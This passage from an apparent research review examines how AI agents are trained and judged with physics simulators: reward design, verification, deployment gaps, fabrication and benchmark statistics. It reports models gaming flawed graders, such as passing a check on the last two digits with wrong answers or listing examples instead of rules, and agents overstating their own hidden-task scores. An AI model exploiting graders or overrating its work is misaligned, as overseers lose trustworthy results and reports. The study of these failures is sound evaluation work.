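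When they replaced the partial credit with pass/fail rewards and kept everything else the same, the model reached only 16.7% on the guide task. In a typical update, about 4% of the groups contained any difference in reward, compared with 60% to 90% under partial credit. This makes the explanation convincing, though the size of the drop is less certain because it comes from one run. The change also removed credit both for clearing the early levels and for near misses. The credit for near misses probably mattered more, because the untrained model already produced at least one design that cleared the third level in every case.

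Partial credit didn't make training reliable. When Ding and Do trained one model on three tasks together, it passed 55.0% of the chopper cases. When they repeated the run with only the random seed changed, the model passed 2.3%, about the same as with no training.

### Search, formulas and larger models

An ordinary search program can also use the simulator, so Ding and Do ran several on the same guide cases. The best one adjusts one dimension at a time.

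| Method | Simulations allowed | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Search from the starting design | 10 | 13.3% |
| Search from the starting design | 30 | 73.7% |
| Optics formula alone | none | 27.7% |
| Optics formula, then search | 10 | 81.0% |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 10 turns | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, no training on the task | 10 turns | 98% of the first 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no training on the task | 10 turns | 99% of the first 100 |

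Search needed about three times as many simulations as training to do nearly as well. The gap between the trained model and the search that started from the formula could be due to chance. But two larger models did much better without training on the task, so the experiment shows that a simulator can improve a small model, but not that it can extend what the best models can do.

Ding and Do conclude that the model recovered the relevant physics from reward alone. This may be too strong, because a first guess from the formula passes in 27.7% of cases, while the trained model never passed on its first turn. The model may instead have learned a useful way to correct a design after seeing a measurement, without learning the formula.

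The 76.7% pass rate also slightly overstates the result, since only about 80% of the passing designs, or about 61% of all cases, passed at every fresh seed. The improvement doesn't depend on borderline designs, because under a stricter 2% tolerance the trained model still passed 67.0% of cases and the untrained one 3.7%.

### Rewarding accurate equation solvers

Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, trained models to write programs that solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as temperature or water height vary over space and time. A program can run without errors and still give a badly wrong answer, so their reward multiplies a validity gate by two measures of accuracy:

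R = V × exp(−L₁/T₁) × exp(−L₂/T₂)

V is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in the right format, and 0 otherwise. L₁ is the relative difference between the program's solution and a hidden reference solution. L₂ compares how far each solution is from satisfying the equation. The constants T₁ and T₂ set how fast credit falls as these errors grow, and an error equal to its constant leaves 37% of the credit.

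This formula gives invalid programs no reward, and the untrained models rarely wrote valid ones. Cai and colleagues therefore trained the models on examples of working solvers before using the reward. After both stages, a 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate for a single program rose from 0% to 68% on eight families of equations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger but now old model, scored 24%.

This looks like the opposite of Ding and Do's result, in which the larger models stayed ahead. One likely reason is that Cai and colleagues asked for a program in a single attempt, while Ding and Do let every model test and revise its designs. Training may help most when a model can't test its work.

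A graded reward made much less difference in Cai and colleagues' study than in the neutron experiment, where the loss without it was 60 points. Their 7-billion-parameter model passed 58% of the time when they rewarded validity alone, compared with 71% when they added the first accuracy term. After the first stage of training, the model already wrote some valid programs and some invalid ones, so its attempts often earned different scores even under an all-or-nothing reward. In the neutron task, nearly every attempt failed. All-or-nothing rewards can therefore work if success is neither too rare nor too common, but rewarding validity alone does not encourage the model to make valid programs more accurate.

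### Simulators that write the questions

*Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator to produce reference answers rather than to test anything the model designs. Its system, Sim2Reason, assembles random mechanical scenes from parts such as pulleys, springs and sliding blocks, and simulates them in MuJoCo. A template then turns each scene into a question, such as how fast a block is moving after three seconds. The simulated value is the reference answer, and the model gets a reward if its final number is within 5% of it.

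The 5% tolerance allows for numerical error in the simulation, but it also allows wrong reasoning that happens to give a close answer. For example, when a block slides on a movable wedge in a larger system, a model can sometimes treat the block and wedge as one solid object and still get the right number. To remove such questions, Prabhudesai and colleagues simulate each scene again with one part missing or one joint glued solid. If the answer doesn't change, they discard the question because it didn't depend on that part or joint.

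This filter removes about 15% of the questions. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 5.7% on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad before training, 7.1% after training on unfiltered questions and 13.2% after training on filtered ones. The test has only 77 problems, so the gain from filtering is between four and five problems, and its true size is uncertain. A gain is plausible because every shortcut question rewards the model for ignoring part of the physics.

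The reward is all-or-nothing, so in many groups every answer would get the same score. Sim2Reason replaces those groups with new questions until the batch has enough groups with mixed scores. This is the second of the two remedies in *What Broke & Why*, and it is practical because the simulator can easily produce more questions.

| Model | Simulator questions, before → after | Olympiad problems, before → after |
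|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.8% → 12.5% | 5.7% → 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% → 16.3% | 10.7% → 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.0% → 17.0% | 16.1% → 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.9% → 21.9% | 19.8% → 25.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.8% → 17.4% | 35.6% → 40.0% |

The olympiad gains are between 4 and 8 points, somewhat less than the 5 to 10 in the abstract. Each gain amounts to only three to six problems, but all five models improved. Qwen2.5-32B also improved from 34.4% to 52.3% on questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam and from 78.4% to 82.8% on a set of mathematics problems.

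The project page for *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* lists less uniform results. The 7-billion-parameter model gained only 1.3 points on olympiad problems. A 72-billion-parameter model improved on the olympiad problems but fell from 56.1% to 52.2% on textbook mechanics.

Imitation worked worse than reinforcement learning in two studies, one by Ding and Do and the other by Prabhudesai and colleagues. Qwen3-8B got worse at an early version of the guide task after training on its own successful attempts, and the 32-billion-parameter model's olympiad score fell by 3.9 points after it trained on solutions from stronger models. Imitation may have done worse because successful examples don't show a model which of its own moves to avoid.

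### How far the gains carry over

Prabhudesai and colleagues describe their result as transfer from simulation to the real world, where "the real world" means real exam problems that mostly use the same idealised mechanics as the simulator. This is still a useful kind of transfer, because the olympiad problems have different wording and authors.

More than half of the 3-billion-parameter model's olympiad gain could come from general practice at calculation, because its score also rose, from 5.7% to 10.0%, after training on a public set of 17,000 mathematics problems. The remaining gain of about three points, or two to three problems, is the best estimate of what the simulated physics added for that model.

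After training, the 32-billion-parameter model also solved a problem about a rocket leaving a planet near a star in four of eight attempts, compared with none before. Sim2Reason's library of parts can't represent this problem. Because this is a single chosen example, it doesn't show how common such gains are.

Cai and colleagues tested their models more systematically, on ten equations absent from training. With eight programs allowed per equation, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate was 57% after reinforcement learning, up from 28% after the first stage alone. Some of the new equations were similar to those used in training. The heat equation, for example, is a reaction–diffusion equation without the reaction term. The model did well on that one but still did poorly on others, including an equation for waves in shallow water.

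In the neutron study, the model trained on the guide-matching task also improved from 18% to 34% on the rejected guide task. Copying two numbers from the prompt solves nearly all of the rejected task, so the gain is weak evidence of better design skill. The model mostly learned to propose valid shapes, since designs that failed before simulation dropped from 73 to 20.

None of these studies built an object that a trained model had designed or compared a trained model's predictions with a new measurement. Neither Ding and Do nor Cai and colleagues reported grading their trained models' work with a second simulator. The evidence supports transfer to longer guides, related equations and written problems, but doesn't show whether a model trained this way designs better physical objects.

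### When the test becomes the reward

A high simulator score is harder to interpret once a model has been trained on that simulator's scores, because the model may have become better at the task or may have learned to produce answers that this simulator scores highly.

In Sim2Reason, for example, models' accuracy on the simulated questions has a rank correlation of 0.79 with their accuracy on olympiad problems, where 1 would mean that both tests put the models in the same order. Prabhudesai and colleagues therefore suggest using the simulated questions as a cheap benchmark. But after training, Qwen2.5-32B scored higher than the untrained Qwen3-30B on the simulated questions (21.9% against 14.8%) and lower on the olympiad problems (25.2% against 35.6%). The trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models also beat Qwen3-30B on the simulated questions, and they trailed it by even more on the olympiad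 problems. The benchmark may rank models fairly well if none of them has trained on it, but it ranks these trained models too high.

Held-out cases solve part of the problem. In the neutron study, the reward on the training cases kept rising, but the pass rate on held-out cases was 50.0% after 120 updates, 73.0% after 220 and 56.7% after 340. Choosing a model by reward alone would have favored the one at 340 updates over the better one at 220. Held-out cases also lose some independence once researchers use them to choose which version of a model to keep. The chosen pinhole model passed 51.0% of the cases that Ding and Do had used to choose it, but 44.3% of a fresh set.

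New cases can't reveal a flaw in the simulator itself, because the same simulator grades them. This limits what can be concluded from *SciDesignBench* (van Dijk and Vrkic, 2026), which uses the same simulators as a benchmark and as a source of rewards. Van Dijk and Vrkic trained an 8-billion-parameter model separately in three areas and tested it on new goals. Its success rate rose from 30% to 41% at modifying drug molecules, from 24% to 36% at choosing doses, and from 42% to 59% at fitting molecules to proteins. They saw no reward hacking, but they warn that the simulators are simplified and that a model could exploit the ones fitted to past data.

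Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the training record can't settle the matter. Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. The reward depends only on the total:

probability of acceptance = probability of a correct answer + probability of an accepted wrong answer

If the same grader accepted the same answers but all of them were correct, the model would receive the same rewards and change in the same way. The training records would be identical in both cases, so no analysis of the records alone could tell the cases apart. An expert can see that something is wrong with floating solar panels, but only by using knowledge that isn't built into the simulator.

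Moya and colleagues also trained a small model to replace digits according to rules, using a grader that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a wrong answer with the right ending. After training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made the flaw easy to exploit and had first taught the model to exploit it some of the time, so these figures show that such a failure is possible but not that it is typical.

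Researchers disagree about how often training makes such errors worse. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), one account holds that training works despite a fair amount of noise in the grader and that any exploits come from the original model, while another holds that training amplifies them. The kind of error probably matters, because random mistakes tend to average out over many attempts, while a simulator with a bug overrates the same designs every time. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) describe a systematic gap in a grader. When a puzzle asks for a general rule, models trained with verifiable rewards often list the answer for each example instead, and the grader accepts it. They found no such behaviour in models without that training.

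As a remedy, Moya and colleagues checked some of the accepted answers by other means and used the results to steer training away from the wrong ones. When they checked a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% of the final model's answers were correct, compared with 97.2% when they checked all of them. For a physical design, the check could be a more accurate simulation or a laboratory measurement. Checks that influence training become part of the reward, so the final test needs another source of evidence that nobody has used to train or select the model.

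## Why a design that passes in simulation can fail elsewhere

A simulated aircraft can fly well while a real copy of it crashes, for any of three reasons. The program may have solved its equations inaccurately, for instance because it divided the air around the wing into cells that were too large. It may have solved them accurately but using the wrong physics or material data, such as a battery that delivers more current than the real one. Or it may have simulated every flight accurately, but the real aircraft met a crosswind and none of the simulated flights included one.

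A design that passes in simulation can fail elsewhere because of numerical error, model error or untested conditions, and each needs its own remedy. Smaller mesh cells can reduce numerical error, but they won't correct wrong battery data in the model, and correcting that data won't show how the design behaves in a crosswind.

### Verification and validation

Engineers use separate terms for checking a program's mathematics and checking its realism. *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)*, a guide from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), defines verification as determining whether a computational model fits its mathematical description, and validation as determining whether the model accurately represents the real application. Uncertainty quantification means working out how much the results change when the inputs vary. The fabrication corners in the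 photonic chip tests are a simple version of this.

Verification doesn't need an experiment. A common method is to repeat a simulation on finer and finer grids and check whether the result approaches a fixed value. The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on a NASA website, demonstrates this by calculating pressure recovery for the air inlet of a supersonic aircraft. Pressure recovery is the fraction of the incoming air's total pressure that remains after the air passes through the inlet.

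| Grid spacing (finest = 1) | Pressure recovery | Change from the coarser grid |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96178 | |
| 2 | 0.96854 | +0.00676 |
| 1 | 0.97050 | +0.00196 |

The second change is smaller than the first by a factor of about 3.45. If each further halving of the spacing shrinks the change by the same factor, all the remaining changes add up to

0.00196 / (3.45 − 1) = 0.0008

so the answer on an infinitely fine grid would be about 0.9713. The tutorial adds a safety factor of 1.25 to the estimated error and gives an error band of 0.103%.

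The coarsest grid is off by about 1%, but it has only a sixteenth as many points as the finest, which makes it attractive for a search that has to run thousands of simulations. The error does little harm if it is the same for every design, because the ranking doesn't change. If it varies between designs, the search will tend to pick those whose performance the coarse grid overestimates.

Nearly identical grids give nearly identical answers whether or not the simulation has converged, so NPARC recommends that the grid spacing differ by at least 10% in a convergence check. If an agent refines its grid by only 2% and sees no change, it has almost no evidence that its simulation has converged.

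NPARC also points out that, even with a careful check, the value the answers approach as the grid gets finer may differ from the true physical value. If the program models turbulence incorrectly, a finer grid brings the result closer to an incorrect value.

### When the model is wrong

Agents that design with simulators can easily verify a result without validating it. *An LLM-Orchestrated Agent for Directional-Coupler Design with Self-Consistent Eigenmode and FDTD Validation* (2026) describes an agent that designs couplers, in which light passes between two neighbouring waveguides. One program proposes the dimensions and another simulates the result. In one case, the coupler sent 49.8% of the light across.

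But a second simulator adds little protection if it shares the first one's assumptions. Both programs treat the chip as two-dimensional, and the agent fitted its design correction to the same two-dimensional model that was then used to check it. The paper acknowledges that the 0.498 shows only self-consistency and doesn't predict how a fabricated coupler would behave. This isn't validation in ASME's sense, despite the word in the paper's title.

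*Autonomous agentic design for photonics* (Kharel, Khavasi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how large simulation errors can be. The team, from the simulation company Flexcompute, had Claude Opus 4.7 reproduce a published modulator before trying to improve it. The electrode that carries the modulator's electrical signal should have an impedance close to 50 ohms, to match the equipment that drives it. The published impedance is about 48 ohms, but the agent's first simulation gave about 15, along with roughly twice the published signal loss.

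The two main causes were that the solver had picked out the wrong pattern of waves in the electrode and that the agent had counted part of the semiconductor junction's effect twice. The agent identified both faults in its notes. A human engineer then fixed them and made three further changes that the agent hadn't suggested, including a finer grid around part of the electrode. This brought the impedance to between 47 and 48 ohms.

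The agent could tell that something was wrong because it had a published number to compare with, but a new device has no such number. A simulation that wrongly gave 15 ohms would make the design look bad. Wrongly giving 50 would be a more serious error, because the design would look like a success.

The corrected model also reproduced the measured response of an existing modulator at frequencies up to 45 gigahertz. This is evidence for the model, but some of the agreement comes from fitting, because the engineer had set the junction's capacitance and resistance to match published behaviour. The agent then used the model to design nine new modulators with predicted bandwidths of 29 to 40 gigahertz, compared with about 26 gigahertz for the measured modulator.

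Whether the validation covers those nine designs depends on how much they differ from the measured device. ASME's *VVUQ Intro Module Part 3 Validation* (2025) lists comparing the intended range of use with the validated range as one consideration for judging a model. ASME's *VVUQ Intro Module Part 1 Credibility* (2025) adds the consequences of an inaccurate result. Optimisation makes both the comparison and the consequences harder to assess, because its purpose is to move away from existing designs.

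Another of the agent's designs shows a model error that refining the grid would not reveal. Modulators work by moving electric charge in silicon that contains small amounts of other elements, called dopants. The agent's best ring-shaped modulator has an island of dopant 300 nanometres wide and 100 high, with perfectly sharp edges. In a factory, the dopant scatters as it enters the silicon and spreads further when the chip is heated. Kharel and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator doesn't model this, and suggest also giving the agent a simulator of the manufacturing process.

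The ring modulator results have some indirect support. Over 39 attempts, the agent's designs followed about the same trade-off between efficiency and capacitance as a decade of published modulators, although nobody had shown the agent that comparison. This makes a gross error in the simulator less likely, but it provides little evidence about whether the best design, with its sharp-edged island, would perform as predicted.

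### Why the winning design tends to disappoint

Choosing the design with the highest score makes all these errors worse, even if the simulator is right on average. Suppose the true quality of the possible designs has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the simulator adds a random error with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A design picked at random has an expected error of zero. But a design is more likely to score highest out of 100 if its error is positive, so the winner's error is usually positive.

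The size of the effect takes three steps to work out:

1. The scores combine quality and error, so their standard deviation is √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.118.
2. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score is therefore about 2.51 × 1.118 = 2.8.
3. True quality accounts for 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 80% of the variance in the scores, so on average it accounts for 80% of the winning score. The winner is really worth about 2.2.

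| Designs tried | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 0.9 |

A longer search is still worthwhile in this example because the winner's true quality grows along with the overstatement. With a perfect simulator, the best of 100 designs would have a quality of 2.5, so the errors reduce the winner's quality by about 0.3 as well as inflating its score.

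The calculation assumes that quality and error both follow normal distributions, that the error doesn't depend on the quality, and that the 100 designs are independent of one another. Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution, but a bug in the simulator can make them more common. Suppose that ten of 10,000 designs trigger a bug that adds 5 to their scores. One of those ten will almost always get the highest score. That score will average about 6.7, but the design's true quality will average only 1.4, so the longer search gives a worse result than a search through 100 designs unaffected by the bug.

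An optimiser can do even worse, because it bases new designs on earlier results. Once it finds a design that the simulator overrates, as the solar-panel search did with its invisible slivers, it tries similar designs and keeps those that the simulator overrates even more.

In the simple case, anyone who knew both standard deviations could correct the winning score by multiplying it by 0.8. People rarely know how large a simulator's errors are, so it is safer to score the winner again by a method with independent errors. The new score would average 2.2, the design's true quality. GPT-5's best cloning recipes similarly looked less impressive when OpenAI retested them.

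### Scores on conditions the agent never saw

So far this report has assumed that each design has a single true quality, but a real design may do well in calm air and badly in wind. The best evidence on how agents cope with conditions they haven't tested comes from OWE-Bench, the set of 26 long engineering tasks in which Cole and colleagues audited attempts at cheating. Eight tasks are in software, five in physical engineering, six in machine learning and seven in scientific computing. Agents have 4 to 18 hours for each task. They can develop their work on provided cases, and a separate program then grades it on hidden ones.

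In one task, an agent has eight hours to design an electric aircraft. It receives a brief, a working starting design, a parts catalogue and the autopilot's code, but it can't run the simulator that will grade the result. It can make twelve test flights, measure parts within a limited budget, and write its own models of the physics. The grader then flies the aircraft in 34 hidden conditions, which cover three missions and vary the wind, the aircraft's construction and its mechanisms. Of 112 attempts by fourteen models, only one, by Claude Fable 5.2, reached the maximum score.

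Because the tasks measure different things, Cole and colleagues convert each result to a common scale:

score = (r − b) / (c − b)

Each score is the fraction of the distance a design closed between the starting point's result and a ceiling, which is usually an estimate of what is achievable. Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best average, 54.6%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 44.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 with 41.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 41.2%. The best model's designs therefore closed a little over half the distance to the ceiling on average, which doesn't mean that 54.6% of them worked.

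The scores are also low partly because Cole and colleagues rejected any task on which a leading agent averaged two thirds of the way to the ceiling. They kept 26 of roughly 400 tasks that had passed automated checks.

The deployment gap is the score on the provided cases minus the score on the hidden ones. To measure it, Cole and colleagues graded each agent's final submission on both sets with the same formula. They could do this for 21 of the 26 tasks. In four of the others, the submission is itself a forecast for the hidden cases, so it can't be run on the provided ones. In the fifth, the extra grading would have cost too much. The average gap was 18 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.0 to 19.3.

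This average combines very different situations:

| Task | How the provided cases relate to the hidden ones | Average gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete buildings | similar | 3.1 |
| Machine parts from 3D scans | supplied with their answers | 10.3 |
| Electric aircraft | deliberately different | 13.2 |
| Free-form parts from calibrated drawings | supplied with their answers | 19.2 |
| Machine parts from drawings | supplied with their answers | 19.3 |
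| Bearing faults on unfamiliar machines | deliberately different | 66.9 |
| Cloud gaps in satellite images | deliberately different | 69.9 |

The last two tasks require something that works on machines or regions absent from the provided data, so a large gap is expected on them. Without them, the average gap falls to 12 points. A gap also doesn't prove that the agent fitted its work too closely to the provided cases, because the hidden cases may be harder.

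A raw gap can also be misleadingly small. On the concrete buildings, Cole and colleagues found that the gap for six models was about 11 points larger than the gap for the best-known designs. The raw gap of 3.1 may therefore look small because the hidden buildings are slightly easier for a good design.

In the machine-drawing task, Gemini 4 Argon's best program for turning drawings into parts rebuilt both provided examples perfectly. It scored 0.14 on a hidden flange, because the outline was too large and the top edge was wrong, and 0 on a hidden bracket. Argon had the largest average gap between provided and hidden cases of any model, 35 points. If Cole and colleagues had graded on the provided cases, Argon would have ranked fifth instead of eighth.

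### What the agents expected

A gap between scores on the provided and hidden cases would be less of a problem if the agents could predict it. Cole and colleagues tested this by giving each model the instructions and log from each of its runs and asking it to forecast both scores. All fourteen models overestimated their scores on the hidden cases, by 21 points on average. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, but they did so in only 55% of runs.

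The 21-point overestimate and the 18-point gap overlap, so adding them would be a mistake. The models predicted a gap of only 5.5 points. That underprediction explains roughly 12 points of the overestimate, and the remaining 9 or so come from overrating the work even on the provided cases.

The forecasts were made from the logs after the runs, so they may differ from what an agent would have said when it submitted. But the estimates agents made during their runs were no better, and exceeded the hidden scores by 25 points. In about half the runs, the agent mentioned a risk that the work wouldn't generalise, but the forecasts for those runs were just as optimistic.

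Telling agents to check more carefully didn't help. Cole and colleagues took 192 finished submissions for the concrete buildings and a software task, and gave new runs of the same models an hour to improve them. They also told some of these runs to test every change on the provided cases and to keep the original if nothing beat it. Those runs resubmitted the original 18% of the time, compared with 3% for the others, but their average score was no higher. In 80 of the 92 runs that made a submission worse, the score on the provided cases stayed level or rose, so testing on those cases couldn't reveal the damage.

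The provided cases were much better for choosing between designs than for predicting how well the designs would do. If an agent submitted one of its eight attempts at random, it would score 25.8 on average over the 21 tasks. Choosing the attempt with the best score on the provided cases raises this to 32.2, and choosing with knowledge of the hidden scores would raise it to 38.0. For the aircraft, choosing by the provided cases achieves 83% of the possible gain. An engineer could therefore reasonably use a simulator's scores to decide which aircraft to build without trusting them to predict how well it will perform.

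Most of the hidden cases in the physical tasks are simulated or computed, so the 18 points don't measure the gap between simulation and reality. The aircraft is flown only in simulation, and a program checks the concrete buildings against a design code. If the flight simulator overstated the lift of every wing, an aircraft could perform equally well in the practice and hidden flights but be unable to take off in reality. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that simulated performance is no substitute for real life.

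### Building what the agent designed

To measure how much a simulated result differs from reality, someone has to build the design. Kharel and colleagues built none of the devices their agent designed, and they list learning from fabrication and measurement as a future step.

No one has yet built the transmitter that Liang and Nagulu (2026) designed with Claude Opus 4.8 in *TACS-RF*. It sends signals at 240 to 251 gigahertz, far above the frequencies that phones use. The agent took less than a week with some human guidance, compared with an estimated two to three months by hand. In simulation, the transmitter puts out 5.1 to 6.3 dBm, or about 3.2 to 4.3 milliwatts. Liang and Nagulu compare this with two published signal sources, which put out 1 to 2 dBm and 5.4 to 7.2 dBm, and call their result highly competitive.

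That comparison may not hold for a finished chip. The simulation includes unwanted electrical effects calculated from the transistor layouts, but a person still has to assemble the parts into a complete chip. If the assembled chip lost 1 decibel more than predicted, its output would fall to between 4.1 and 5.3 dBm, entirely below the range of the stronger published source.

In *VortexChat*, Chong, Wu and colleagues (2026) built and measured a device that an AI agent had designed. The agent, based on the open-weight model LLaMA 3.1-70B, designs silicon structures that emit vortex beams, whose wavefronts twist like a corkscrew. It uses a neural network to propose a layout, an optimiser to turn the layout into one a factory can make, and a simulator to test the result.

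Chong and colleagues asked the agent for a device with four inputs, each producing a beam with a different amount of twist, at wavelengths of 750 to 900 micrometres. The first refined layout did not meet the requirements in simulation, so the agent changed the optimiser's settings and produced a second, which met them all. The researchers then etched the pattern into silicon 200 micrometres thick and scanned the beams that came out.

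The measurements agreed closely with the simulation. Mode purity, the share of a beam's energy that has the intended twist, was above 85% in simulation and above 84% in the measurements for all four beams across the whole band. The largest leakage between channels was about 5.0% in simulation and 5.2% when measured.

The efficiency is harder to judge. It measured between −5.0 and −4.6 decibels, which means that 32% to 35% of the input power leaves in the intended direction. The maximum is 50%, because the device radiates from both faces. If both faces emit equal amounts, the total is 63% to 69%. Chong and colleagues also ran their agent on 100 similar tasks in simulation, where they required at least 70% at every wavelength they checked. The built device would narrowly miss that standard, though it may have had a different target, and some of the loss may come from the waveguide that feeds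 it.

The agent succeeded on 71 of the 100 simulated tasks, and its successful designs had an average efficiency of 77.5% at the central wavelength, where the requirement was 75%. A loss of three percentage points in manufacturing would push the average successful design below the requirement, even if the simulation were otherwise accurate.

The device is also a favourable case. Electromagnetic waves in silicon are very well understood, unlike protein binding, where software confidence did not predict which targets would be hard. The wavelengths are also long, so an edge misplaced by one micrometre is off by about 0.1% of the wavelength. For the same relative accuracy, the four-wavelength chip that Momeni and colleagues set as a task would need its edges placed to within about 1.6 nanometres.

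The close agreement shows that an AI agent's design can work in hardware as simulated, but a single design can't show how often this happens. Even if only half of such designs worked as predicted, one success would be unsurprising. To estimate the failure rate, researchers would need to build a batch of designs that had passed in simulation, chosen without regard to how promising they looked, and report every result.

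## Cost, statistical power and coverage

Building a batch of an agent's designs and reporting every result would show how often designs that succeed in simulation also work when built, but it would cost far more than simulating them. Writing the tasks and running the agent also cost money. These costs limit how many tasks a test contains, and therefore what readers can conclude from its scores.

### What a verdict costs

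| Kind of cost | What it pays for | Money and time |
|---|---|---|
| Running the grader | one simulated neutron instrument in NeutronGym | 33 milliseconds on one processor core |
| Running the grader | one submission's practice cases in an OWE-Bench task | about 1.5 hours on a B300 graphics processor |
| Model use | one photonic design task, three leading configurations | about $5, $11 or $37; 92 to 120 minutes |
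| Model use | one PLE task, best configuration | $17.18; 63 minutes |
| Model use | one OWE-Bench attempt, top-scoring model | $105.08; limit of 4 to 18 hours |
| Task writing | one PLE task written by an engineer | $4,663 in pay |
| Task writing | expert checking and hardening of one PLE task built by AI agents | $3,157 in pay |
| Laboratory | protein recipes on Ginkgo's robots | about 200 a day |
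| Laboratory | attempted syntheses in the A-Lab | about 21 a day |

Writing a task costs $4,663 once, however many models attempt it. The best configuration costs $17.18 a run, so it would have to attempt a task about 271 times to cost as much as writing it. Han and colleagues paid engineers roughly $335,000 for all 85 tasks, whereas running one configuration three times on every task costs about $4,400 at the best configuration's price. The $3,157 figure excludes the cost of the AI agents that built the task, so co-authoring saves less than the $1,500 difference between the two writing costs.

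Configurations that pass the same number of tasks can differ widely in model cost. Three of those that Momeni and colleagues tested passed five tasks each, at about $26 per pass for GPT-6.1 Sol, $57 for Opus 5.5 and $192 for GPT-6 Astra, although Astra's designs had the best average score. These costs exclude simulation and infrastructure, part of which Flexcompute covered with free credits.

Evaluations quickly become expensive when agents work for hours. At list prices, the 2,912 attempts in OWE-Bench cost about $216,000 in model time, excluding hardware. GPT-6 Astra cost $234.63 per attempt, more than twice as much as the top-scoring Claude Fable 5.2.

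Grading can also take too much computing time. One OWE-Bench task is to produce faster software for a particular graphics processor. Scoring its 112 submissions on the practice cases would have taken about 168 hours on that processor, so Cole and colleagues left that measurement out.

Ding and Do reduced simulation time by compiling each instrument layout only once. McStas normally translates and compiles an instrument before each run, which takes about 2.4 seconds however few neutrons it then simulates. Ding and Do instead reuse the compiled instrument and change only the numbers, which works as long as the layout stays the same. For their main training run, this cuts the simulation time on one core from more than nine hours to about eight minutes.

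Laboratories are several orders of magnitude slower than simulators. One processor core could simulate about 2.6 million neutron instruments in a day, while Ginkgo's robots tested about 200 recipes. A laboratory with a high daily rate can still take days to return a single result, because a sample may wait in a queue or need time to grow. Ingredients can be a small part of the expense. The best protein mixture from the Ginkgo project cost about $1,283 per litre, or 13 cents for a tenth of a millilitre, and the robots, staff and repeat measurements presumably cost much more.

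### Why shorter runs are not a cheap substitute

Giving the agents less time saves money, but it changes what the test measures and can reverse the ranking of two models. Cole and colleagues ran six models at time limits from 1/128 of the normal limit upwards. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the normal one. The two were level at a quarter, and Fable 5.2 led by 10 points at the full limit.

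A time limit can affect scores even if no agent reaches it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on the aircraft task when Cole and colleagues told it that it had eight hours instead of four, although 38 of its 48 runs with the eight-hour limit finished within four hours. The model seems to plan its work around the stated deadline. Scores from tests with different time limits are therefore hard to compare, even if the agents used similar amounts of time.

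### What 26 tasks can show

Suppose that a test's tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. The pass rate on the sample then gives an estimate of the pass rate on the pool, and a Wilson interval shows how uncertain that estimate is. For a pass rate p on n tasks, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The best photonic agents passed five of 26 tasks. The 95% Wilson interval for their pass rate is (0.266 ± 0.169) / 1.148, or about 9% to 38%. With so few tasks, the result can't distinguish an agent that passes one task in ten from one that passes more than a third.

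Comparing two models is harder still. Suppose that one would pass 20% of the pool and the other 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² ≈ 290

independent tasks. With 26 tasks per model, the chance of detecting it is only about 13%. A set that small can reliably separate a model that passes 20% from one that passes about 55%, but not much less than that. At the price Han and colleagues paid for expert-written tasks, 290 of them would cost about $1.35 million, while running the best PLE configuration once on each would cost about $5,000. Task writing is therefore usually what keeps these tests small.

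The figure of 290 is for unrelated results, as if each model had its own set of tasks. In practice, both models attempt the same tasks, and tasks that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. If the better model passes every task that the weaker one passes, which is the most favourable case, roughly 80 shared tasks would be enough.

OWE-Bench shows how much it helps to compare models task by task. Claude Fable 5.2's average score has a 95% interval of 46.2 to 63.0, and GPT-6 Astra's runs from 36.5 to 51.9. If those averages came from separate sets of tasks, the interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 22 points, so the lead could be chance. Cole and colleagues paired the scores by task and got an interval of 3.7 to 17.1. An interval that narrow would take nearly three times as many tasks without pairing. Fable 5.2 scored higher on only 16 of the 26 tasks, so counting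 wins would not have ruled out chance.

Graded scores also carry more information than passes. In the photonic test, the strongest configuration passed five tasks and the weakest passed two. Even if the strongest also passed both of those two, so that all three differences favored it, the gap could be due to chance, because when two equally good agents differ on three tasks, one of them passes all three a quarter of the time. But the mean scores, 0.474 and 0.125, are much too far apart for chance to be a plausible explanation.

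### Why repeated runs do not replace tasks

Running the same tasks again takes only model time, but it does little to make up for a small task set. Momeni and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in Sonnet 5.5's average score from its three runs of the photonic tasks. The 95% interval was 0.305 to 0.326 when they resampled only the runs, and 0.230 to 0.400, about eight times as wide, when they resampled the tasks as well.

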